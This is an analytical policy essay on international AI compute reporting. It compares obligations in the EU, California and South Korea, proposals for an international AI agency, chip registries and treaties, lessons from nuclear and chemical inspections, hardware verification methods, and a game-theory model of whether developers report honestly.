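*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses a scheme from internet governance. Chips and data centres form the infrastructure layer, models and technical protocols the logical layer, and applications the social layer. Compute reports and chip registries belong mostly to the infrastructure layer, model registries to the logical layer, and the EU's database of high-risk systems to the social layer, which helps to explain why the records are so scattered. Companies such as Google work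 in all three layers, and Sabbah and Uziel conclude that no single organisation can capture everything such companies do. They accept that some subjects, including training data and AI agents, cut across the layers. A compute allocation disclosure also cuts across them, because it shows how much infrastructure a company uses for research and how much for customers.

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) used a language model to help sort 327 documents by theme. The documents came from the G20, the African Union and two Asia-Pacific groups, APEC and ASEAN. The researchers checked the quotations by hand and then mapped the connections between themes. All four groups shared ten priorities, including education, gender equality and the digital economy. Neither compute reporting nor model registration was among them, which suggests that a proposal for shared compute records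 would have to compete for these governments' attention.

Turobov and colleagues also found "functional equivalence", in which different rules serve the same purpose. To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC favours supervised trials of new products and the African Union favours more representative data. If the finding is right, countries could accept one another's rules without making them identical. But official documents show only what governments intend, so someone would still have to measure whether the two approaches work equally well.

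### One model, several authorities

None of these maps shows which facts each office receives. Suppose an American company sells the earlier example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, in Europe, California and South Korea. The company has annual revenue of several billion dollars and no Korean office. The last two columns compare this model with Heron, which had used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by its release.

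| Authority | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Example model | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the developer passes the threshold or learns that it will | Evidence that the model passes, including its compute | Yes | Yes |
| **EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate** | Serious incident | Without undue delay | What happened and possible remedies | Yes | Yes |
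| **EU AI Office** | Formal request | Set in the request | Technical documents and answers | Yes | Yes |
| **California Office of Emergency Services** | Internal use of a model above 10^26 FLOP by a large developer | Normally every three months | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| **California Office of Emergency Services** | Critical safety incident with a model above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Date, short description and why the incident qualifies | No | Yes |
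| **South Korean science ministry** | Model above 10^26 FLOP that meets the other legal conditions | After the safety assessment | Results of the company's risk management | No | Perhaps |
| **South Korean science ministry** | Foreign company above a size limit | When it meets the limit | Name of its local representative | Yes | Yes |
| **White House task force** | Security incident | None published | The incident and the repair | Yes | Yes |

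The example model leads to little duplicate reporting. Only the EU requires its compute figure, and only an accident could lead to two similar reports, one to the EU and one to the US federal government. The gaps in reporting are larger. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California and South Korea receive no safety filing about it because their compute thresholds are both more than two and a half times what the developer used.

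Heron leads to more duplicate reporting. If its agent disables a hospital's computers, the developer may have to report the same accident to the AI Office, California and the White House task force, and possibly to New York from January 2027. Heron's compute figure still goes only to the AI Office, because California and South Korea use compute to decide who must file but don't ask for the figure.

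Differences in how compute is counted could widen these gaps. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines, both count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's law includes later fine-tuning but has no explicit rule on synthetic data, so the developer might count only 9 × 10^25 and conclude that it is exempt.

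The EU and California also have different rules on when an updated model counts as new, so an official comparing their records could not be sure that both described the same version. The cloud provider's record of chip-hours could help to settle such questions, but none of the authorities in the table routinely receives it.

### The case against overlap, and the case for it

Overlapping rules cost money that could go into safety. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said that organisations spend effort reconciling requirements instead of improving their practices, and that small organisations and public bodies suffer most. Governments also duplicate work. If five authorities want to check compute figures, each must hire engineers from the same small pool. Small campaign groups can't attend every forum, so a scattered system may give the largest companies more influence.

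A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can also study the thresholds and train where it has the fewest duties. According to the Carnegie Endowment, fragmentation makes it harder to hold governments accountable, and dissatisfied countries can set up rival bodies that weaken the existing ones. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found that a well-designed central institution might deter forum shopping and coordinate policy.

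*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for decentralised work. It compares AI governance to the internet, which reroutes information when a connection fails. If several institutions do similar work, the failure of one does less damage, and governments can learn from the differences between them. Small groups of like-minded countries can also move faster than a global body. For example, the G7 wrote its code of conduct for AI developers within a year of ChatGPT's release, and dozens of other governments then supported it.

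Events since then have strengthened their case. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the United States lost its compute reporting duty, but the EU's duty took effect that August and covers American developers that sell there. If the world had relied on one system run from Washington, one executive order could have ended it. Roberts and colleagues add that a powerful central body would attract industry lobbying.

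Kerry and colleagues wrote for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, two think tanks that receive money from large AI companies. Both say donors do not influence their findings. Kerry and colleagues also concede part of the opposing case, warning that companies can exploit differences between rules and that these differences can start a race to the bottom.

The internet comparison is weaker for confidential records because extra copies make a leak more likely, even though they also make a message more likely to arrive. At the earlier illustrative risk of 2 percent a year for each holder, five holders would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one leak a year.

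Governments also learn from differences in their rules only if someone can compare the results. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds could be a useful natural experiment, but the authorities have no common way to find out what each one caught or missed. Companies must currently write incident reports several times, yet the authorities have no second copy of the compute figure, which would help them find errors.

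Cihon and colleagues warned that locking in a poor central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and advised watching whether the fragmented system organises itself. For compute records, a practical sign of this would be that two authorities can tell when they hold files on the same model.

### Five ways to join the records

**A common form** would let a developer prepare its basic facts once. The hardest part is compute, because authorities count it differently. The form could list each component of compute separately, such as the main training run, fine-tuning, private synthetic data and the compute behind any merged models. Each authority would add up the components its law includes. In the synthetic data example, California could see both figures and decide whether the developer was exempt.

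This follows a distinction one participant drew at the meeting Tanner and colleagues describe. Data can be interoperable, meaning different systems can read and use them, while laws need only be compatible and can differ in policy. Governments could therefore adopt the form without first agreeing on a threshold, but they would still need legal power to require it. California has no clear power to demand a compute breakdown, so it might have to rely on developers to provide one voluntarily.

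**Shared model identifiers** would show when two records concern the same model. Finance similarly uses a 20-character code to identify a company in many countries' records. An AI code could have one part for the model and another for the version, so California's entry for Heron 1.2 would match the EU's entry for the whole family. For an unreleased model, the code should be a long random number that reveals nothing about the developer. Two authorities could then compare their lists to find the models they had in common, and each would learn nothing about the other's remaining models except how many there were.

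**Mutual recognition** goes further by having one authority accept a report or check made for another. Tanner and colleagues list its building blocks as common terms, common benchmarks and common procedures for assessing whether a company meets the rules. A compute calculation is the easiest to recognise, since any competent engineer can repeat it from the same data. A judgement that a model is safe enough to release is much harder to recognise, because governments differ over how much risk to accept.

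The United States and the EU already recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. Full recognition took years because American officials had to assess the member states' inspectorates one by one. AI authorities would have to examine each other's staff and methods in the same way before accepting each other's approvals. Otherwise companies would take their models to the most lenient authority and use its approval everywhere else.

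California's law already allows a limited, one-way form of recognition. The state can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. A report to the EU would not count, because the provision covers only federal rules.

**A lead authority** would receive the full file, check it and deal with the other authorities. The EU uses this method in data protection, where the regulator in the country of a company's main European office usually leads. Ireland's regulator therefore leads on several of the largest technology companies, and other countries' regulators have complained about slow decisions.

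For the same reason, a rule that gave the lead to a developer's home country would work badly for AI now. Most leading Western developers are American, and the US has no general requirement that they report compute. The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers, but the US government would probably object if it took the lead on American companies.

**Exchanging summaries** would be the smallest step. Each authority might report how many models it had recorded above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and whether it had checked their compute. Without shared identifiers, the authorities couldn't tell which models they had both counted. If the EU recorded 12 models above 10^26 FLOP and South Korea recorded eight, there could be anywhere from 12 to 20 distinct models.

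### What secrecy law blocks

The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that adequately protects it. California's law lets the state's emergency services office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities. US federal officials can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. These rules affect the five methods differently.

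| Method | What another authority would receive | What secrecy law blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Common form** | Whatever the developer files with it directly | Very little, though the form could not include the secret US threshold for covered models |
| **Shared identifiers** | Random numbers | A public index that reveals unreleased models |
| **Mutual recognition** | A certificate that a report is complete or that someone has checked it | The file behind the certificate, which the second authority would need to repeat the check |
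| **Lead authority** | Large parts of the file | Most transfers abroad without a special agreement, and any classified test results |
| **Summaries** | Totals and short conclusions | Totals that reveal one company's figure, where there are few developers |

Developers could remove many of these obstacles by agreeing to let authorities share their records. Companies that plan an international merger often sign waivers so that competition authorities in several countries can discuss their confidential files. A waiver for Heron could let the AI Office send the compute calculation to authorities in California and South Korea, so the developer would have to answer questions about it only once. The developer could limit the waiver to compute and incident reports, excluding test results and descriptions of security.

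A waiver would not release classified information, and a developer with something to hide could refuse to sign. Authorities might offer faster handling to developers that sign, but this would matter little to a company that never has to wait for approval. Governments that want to compare records without a developer's consent will need agreements with one another, and in some places new laws.

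## Proposals for a new international body

Governments could create an organisation whose founding treaty sets out who reports what and who may see it, rather than making separate agreements with one another. In mid-2023 the UN secretary-general and several companies called for an "IAEA for AI", but they said little about how it would work. Later proposals are more detailed. In some, the new body would examine companies and data centres, while in others it would assess governments or keep a list of chips.

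### The International AI Agency

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, describes an International AI Agency that would build on national regulation. A developer would notify its own government before training a model, and the data centre's owner would report to that government on how the chips were used. The agency would write common standards (known as safeguards in the nuclear field) for these national systems and check that companies met them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without a large developer a reason to join.

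Belfield expected the agency to grow in five phases out of existing AI institutes and summits. Only the first two phases have made much progress.

| Phase | Plan in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models | National institutes test the 2025 generation for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | British and American institutes test leading models, mostly by agreement with developers |
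| 2. Link the institutes | Shared methods and secure ways to exchange results | Joint exercises, but no shared store of records |
| 3. Agree safeguards | Summits settle common risk thresholds and security levels, with help from a permanent secretariat | Summits have turned to other subjects and still have no secretariat |
| 4. Monitor compliance | Staff compare companies' publications with laws and test results, and try out remote checks on chips | No international body does this |
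| 5. Inspect | Auditors visit the largest data centres | Not started |

The remote checks in phase 4 would reveal little about a company's work. An auditor would send a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip and time the answer. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy but would not show what it was computing. Chips that serve customers are busy too, so a late answer would matter only if the owner had declared the chip idle.

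In phase 5, inspectors would examine a small random sample of chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring. If a company had tampered with 1 percent of its 100,000 chips, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one tampered chip. Inspectors can sample only from chips they know about, so the agency would also need a chip registry.

### Chips as a reward for compliance

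The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supports the IAEA's work by letting members supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under the agency's safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that the International AI Agency had found compliant.

The agreement would also develop in stages. It would begin with a chip registry, which could start with reports from only Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would then establish a chain of custody, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would make random visits. Next, manufacturers would build security features into the chips, for example to confirm their location or limit how many could work together. Finally, members would withhold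 new chips from any state outside the agency.

The threat would be credible because chips go out of date quickly. If a state complied for a year, stockpiled chips and then left, its developers would soon fall behind. There are also few suppliers to organise. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

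Export controls on chips, including some rented ones, now implement part of this scheme. They lack the reward, a standing promise to supply chips to any state that accepts international safeguards. Without that promise, the controls give an importing country no reason to report to an agency.

The scheme would also divide states into those that supply and those that must ask, as critics say the NPT does. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify. Belfield thinks the most likely version is an agency made up of US allies, without China. It could receive good reports on most Western models but nothing from the developers its members worry about most.

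### Certifying countries instead of companies

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review a different design, which Robert Trager and co-authors published in 2023. Under this design, called jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organisation would set minimum standards and certify the countries whose rules and enforcement met them. A country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries to keep its certificate. Trager and co-authors suggest that developers should need a national licence to train above a compute threshold of about 10^24 FLOP, and that cloud providers should turn away anyone without one.

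Heron's developer would then deal only with its own regulator. The international body would ask whether that regulator received compute reports, employed people who could check them and punished false ones. Its auditors might read a sample of files in the regulator's office, but they would not need to take copies away or enter a data centre.

This design follows three organisations: the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. FATF members review one another's laws and how well they work. FATF publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about transactions with them. This gives listed governments a strong reason to improve, even though FATF cannot search their banks.

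Jurisdictional certification protects developers' secrets better than the other designs, and governments that reject foreign inspectors might still accept it. But a government could maintain good laws while helping a favoured company evade them. The agency in Belfield's plan could detect this by checking the company directly, though Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum.

Trade restrictions would also be hard to use against the countries where they mattered most. A country on FATF's list usually needs the world's large banks more than they need it. The United States, however, is a major supplier of AI products, and it has no general requirement to report training compute, so it would probably fail a serious certification test today. Other countries would be more likely to weaken the standard than to restrict trade in the AI products their companies use most.

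### A register that follows the chips

A narrower proposal would create a non-profit, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, or OHGOOD (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most developers use). It would record who controlled each advanced chip and leave others to determine what the chip computed.

A manufacturer would register every chip it made. When a chip changed hands, the buyer would have to confirm the sale, so that a seller could not hide a chip by inventing a buyer. Cloud providers would also report rentals. Reports of sales and rentals would be due within about seven days. Owners would also report chips that were destroyed, lost or stolen, and the organisation would investigate large losses. It would stop tracking chips that went to low-risk owners, such as someone buying one to play video games.

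OHGOOD could encourage honest records with a deposit. The manufacturer might pay 5 percent of a chip's price, which whoever owned the chip would get back in five yearly instalments. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit is $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. A company with 100,000 new chips would stand to receive $200 million, and could lose some of it if a random check found false entries. Investigators could also use unclaimed instalments to decide where to look for missing chips. The plan needs cooperation only from the few companies at one stage of production, so it might start without a treaty.

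The proposal favours a fully public register. That would help researchers and let rivals report mistakes, but it would expose the data-centre locations that McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep out of a registry. Publishing owners and totals without addresses would keep most of the benefit. A weaker alternative in the proposal would let each state see only the chips on its own territory. This would reassure governments about secrecy but give them no information about one another.

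### Treaties that limit training

The designs described so far could work without limiting how much compute anyone uses, but several treaty proposals would make permission to train depend on the results of the checks.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. For models above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Some tests require a security clearance or deep access to a model, so the institute in the developer's home country might be the only one able to run them, and the other institutes would have to accept its results.

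The existing network has no power to make a company pause. A treaty could give it that task, but each member would also have to change its own law so that companies had to obey the network's call for a pause.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The choice of threshold would largely determine the size of the new body. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed would pass 10^21 FLOP in a little over five weeks, so the lowest threshold would cover thousands of researchers and small firms. A draft by Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models using more than 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That ban would have prohibited the earlier example model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

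*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous AI research while keeping today's applications available. It assumes that the parties will not trust each other, so verification would rely on tracking chips and how their owners use them. This proposal is the hardest to verify because a coalition that missed one large run might have failed at its main purpose, while a reporting agency that missed one model would have an incomplete list.

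Martin and Kelly published two linked articles in November 2026. The first, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. The two claims depend on each other because restraint is a poor choice for a government that cannot tell whether its rival is also restrained.

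| Design | Who supplies the information | What the body examines | What happens to those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **International AI Agency with a chip agreement** | National regulators, companies and chip suppliers | Companies and data centres | Their country loses access to new chips |
| **Jurisdictional certification** | Governments | Laws and enforcement | Certified countries restrict trade with theirs |
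| **OHGOOD** | Chip makers, buyers and cloud providers | Who owns or rents each chip | They lose part of a deposit |
| **Conditional AI safety treaty** | Developers, through AI institutes | Models, security and management | They have to pause development |

### How nuclear and chemical inspectors use declarations

The nuclear and chemical agencies both start from what a state declares. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a government keeps accounts of the nuclear material on its territory. It gives the agency a description of each facility and an opening inventory, and then reports every change. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count and measure a sample of the material, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The central calculation is simple:

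missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A chip registry could use the same calculation. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 50,000 advanced chips, receives 12,000 and sends away or scraps 3,000. It should end the year with 59,000. If inspectors find only 58,200, then 800 are missing.

The IAEA also needs a figure for how large a loss counts as serious. For plutonium it uses 8 kilograms, roughly the amount someone might need to make a bomb. An AI agency could base its own figure on the compute threshold. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40 percent utilisation, the 800 missing chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough to reach the EU's threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 8,000 chips. These figures would fall as chips and algorithms improved, so the agency would have to revise them often.

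The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to compute reporting in that it covers a large civilian industry. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts report to a national authority, which compiles the country's declaration for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The declarations cover the past year and plans for the next one, much as a developer might report completed and planned training. Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the declarations.

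The IAEA and the OPCW can learn the necessary facts without collecting every secret. If a government considers a facility's design especially sensitive, the IAEA can examine the documents in that country and leave them there. OPCW inspectors can set their instruments to show only whether a sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists, so a company's other ingredients stay hidden. An AI inspectorate could similarly read Heron's training logs at the developer's office and take away only the compute figure and a hash of the logs.

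A state can leave secret sites out of its declarations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, including access to more places and the right to collect dust samples that may contain traces of nuclear work. An AI inspectorate could look for hidden data centres by tracking electricity use or by detecting their heat with infrared sensors. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) discuss both methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and draw lessons for AI from past nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and from export controls.

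### What does not carry over

The first problem with the nuclear comparison is who must accept inspection. The NPT's compulsory safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. If an AI agency copied this exemption, its compulsory inspections would not cover the two countries that matter most for AI.

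The number of chips at a site also reveals much less than the amount of plutonium does. The same chips can train a medical model or one built for cyber-attacks, and they carry no trace of past work. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the chemical weapon sarin has no civilian use. AI inspectors would often have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which some older inspection systems never had to do. Once training ends, a developer can also copy the weights to another country within hours. An inspectorate based on compute therefore has its best chance to act before or during training.

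An AI agency would also be harder to staff than nuclear and chemical inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it makes most staff leave after seven years. An AI agency with the same rule would lose people it had trained to the companies it inspects.

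The last difference is how quickly the rules would need to change. Member states first changed the chemical convention's lists of controlled substances in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. An AI treaty with a compute threshold in its main text could become useless in far less time than that. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests following the NPT, which leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the IAEA. An AI treaty could similarly keep its numbers in documents that are easier to amend.

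*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a working paper from the United Nations University, concludes that no existing institution can simply be copied. It recommends that any UN body build norms and consensus, because the UN has little capacity for technical oversight of AI. That would rule out a UN inspectorate, but the UN could still host negotiations to create a separate one, as it did for the IAEA.

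### What an inspectorate could verify now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules through hardware and related records, and rates how ready each is. The table lists those most relevant to compute reports.

| Readiness | Method | What inspectors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Ready** | Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used |
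| **Ready** | Power measurement | Roughly how large a site is and how hard it is running |
| **Ready** | Trade data | Where shipments of chips appear to be going |
| **Ready** | Visits | How many chips are present, and whether the owner's records match |
| **Near-term** | Chip registry | Who should have each chip |
| **Near-term** | Location checks by software | The greatest distance a chip can be from a known point |
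| **Needs research** | Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip did |
| **Needs research** | Cryptographic proof of training | Whether the declared run produced the declared model |
| **Speculative** | Shared control | Whether all the required parties approved a run before it started |

An inspectorate could therefore already test whether a declaration was plausible. Suppose Heron's developer declares a site with 16,000 chips. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site should draw around 22 megawatts. If it draws 60 megawatts, it has enough power for about 43,000 chips, and inspectors have a good reason to visit. But the paper found no published study of how often such estimates raise false alarms, for instance when a climate simulation is mistaken for AI training.

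In one test, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, using data on power, network traffic and how busy the chips were. In practice, that error rate would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software is wrong 5 percent of the time in either direction, it will find 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who is trying to disguise a training run.

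A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server's message within four milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of that server, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the message has to go there and back. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The check would work only for chips reachable over a network, and any others would require a visit in person.

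Inspectors still could not independently measure how much compute went into Heron. Nvidia's H100 chips count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults. An owner can access them through the chip's basic software, so a state that controls the chips could falsify the readings. The secure areas on current chips are also better suited to small tasks on one chip than to a run on thousands. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states with large resources.

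The taxonomy recommends aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, since tamper-proof chips are probably impossible to make. A state may be able to open and alter one chip in a specialist laboratory, but altering thousands would be expensive, and inspectors might find the evidence by sampling chips at random. A secret flaw added at the factory is a more serious danger because every chip in the batch would have it. Inspectors would need access to the design and production of their own measuring equipment.

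*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes another route, which does not rely on the AI chips themselves. Simple verification devices in data centres would record evidence about the work done there, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked would analyse it without revealing the content to either government. Two rivals might agree on a simple device design more easily than on a new AI chip design, but they would still have to build the shared centre and agree where to put it.

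### Whether governments agree on the danger

Critics of an IAEA for AI say that governments had agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons by 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that the main states already saw frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence.

Tests and accidents in 2026 showed that AI agents could break into other organisations' computers. In September, AI company leaders made new commitments to slow development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents experts' assessments of these commitments. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the leaders' warnings require urgent international legal action.

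Governments have not moved as far. The G20 ministers' statement that same month put national sovereignty first, and the United States reviews models through a voluntary and mostly secret process. Belfield was right that tests would produce evidence, but wrong to expect the summits to turn that evidence into safeguards. Agreement on the danger may now be strong enough to support incident reporting, but it is too weak to support a body that could pause a training run.

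### Whether software is too intangible to inspect

A second criticism is that inspectors can count uranium but not software. The reply that training needs a large physical plant is still mostly right, and the largest sites would be hard to hide. Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

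Smaller sites are the problem for an inspectorate, and they are becoming more useful because developers need less compute every year to get the same ability and can train a model in several places at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Frontier training is therefore still visible, but an inspectorate could not assume that it always will be.

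### Whether the great powers would admit inspectors

Both sides of this dispute can cite the history of arms control. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests had failed in 1963, partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept rather than on science. Both knew that inspections provided reassurance and also a chance to spy.

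Rival states usually prefer to use their own inspectors. *Who Watches?*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, found that the parties supplied the inspectors for 58 of 61 verification arrangements in two-country treaties. In treaties with more members, international bodies or other outsiders carried out the inspections in nearly half of the cases. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore start with American and Chinese inspectors and no international agency. Other countries would then depend on what the two governments chose to tell them.

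Neither the US nor the Chinese government is well prepared to work with international inspectors. Inspectors would need a counterpart in the host government who could get them access, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single institution in Washington is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models, and that Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority. The terms of membership also matter. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions. An agency that China could join only under rules written by US allies would look a lot like the kind of deal Salib expects China to reject.

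There are a few signs of practical interest. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sets out how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims that each could check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that practical arrangements need more research and testing. Joint work on measuring devices would not require either country to open a data centre.

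Governments may be reluctant to accuse a powerful country even with inspectors in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states do not invoke such rights when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual readings from a global network of monitors should automatically trigger an AI inspection. Someone would still have to set the threshold, and a powerful state would argue for one that its own data centres would never reach.

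A new international body would also have difficulty overseeing private companies. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes that the OPCW cannot make a private developer in San Francisco hand over its test results. A treaty would bind the United States, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before an inspector could enter the developer's building.

### Whether a new body would arrive in time

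The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not agree on its model for modern inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that an AI agency might also take decades, but thinks each early step would be useful by itself. Events since 2024 only partly support this view, since tests of models have been useful without an agency, but the first two phases have not created much pressure for the third.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Counting from the paper's date, they would be in common use between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can require such meters only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips, and the paper projects that this advantage will fade between about 2032 and 2036. If a new international body waited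 for the meters, new manufacturers could already be selling chips without them.

A registry and visits to count chips could begin now. Governments could also agree now on common chip identifiers and security specifications, as the paper recommends, so that manufacturers could include them in their next designs. An inspectorate that began this way would have to make clear to its members that it could confirm how many chips a site had and roughly how heavily they were used, but not yet what they had been used to train.

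## Whether voluntary coordination can last

Until inspectors can measure training compute themselves, any reporting beyond what the law requires depends on companies and governments choosing to take part. They have to keep reporting honestly even when they could gain by hiding something from a rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough idea of when they will do so.

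### A model of honest reporting

Suppose two developers decide every three months whether to report all their large training runs or conceal one. The same setup applies equally well to two states. The table gives invented payoffs for the developer making the choice.

| | The other reports honestly | The other conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Report honestly** | 3 | 0 |
| **Conceal** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, two developers choosing between honesty and concealment face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains most by concealing while the other is honest, because it sees its rival's plans and keeps its own secret. Both do better if both are honest than if both conceal, since neither has to race against a lead it can only guess at. But concealing is the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, so both conceal and each gets a payoff of 1.

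Repeated rounds can change the outcome. Suppose each developer reports honestly until it discovers that the other has concealed a run, and from then on conceals its own. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with this one, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next time counts as 9 today. If concealment comes to light after k rounds, the concealer gets 5 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that:

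value of honesty = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

value of concealment = (5 × (1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k) ÷ (1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, which gives:

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

A developer therefore stays honest only if it values a payoff at the time of discovery at least half as much as the same payoff today.

| Time until discovery | k | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.71 |
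| 1 year | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.92 |

For a developer with a δ of 0.8, honesty is worth 15, while concealment is worth 9 if it is detected after one round and 16.8 if it is detected after four. The developer would therefore conceal only if the checker were slow. Even when δ is above the minimum, honesty is possible but not certain, because two developers that expect each other to conceal will both do so at any δ.

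The dilemma also disappears if the payoff for being the only company to conceal is less than 3. Companies will usually publish what makes them look good, whether or not anyone checks.

### What the model leaves out

Honesty is harder to sustain with more than two players. Suppose each of six companies has an independent 5 percent chance a year of breaking a promise, and one breach is enough to end the arrangement. The arrangement then has a 74 percent chance of surviving one year and a 21 percent chance of surviving five. Punishment is also harder to target in a group, because a company that stops reporting in response to one cheat withholds information from the honest members too.

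The players may also start from different positions. If a company is so far ahead that mutual concealment is worth 2.5 to it, its minimum δ rises to 0.8 when discovery takes one round and to about 0.95 when it takes four. President Trump has applied this reasoning to China. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but that Trump did not want to go much further, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

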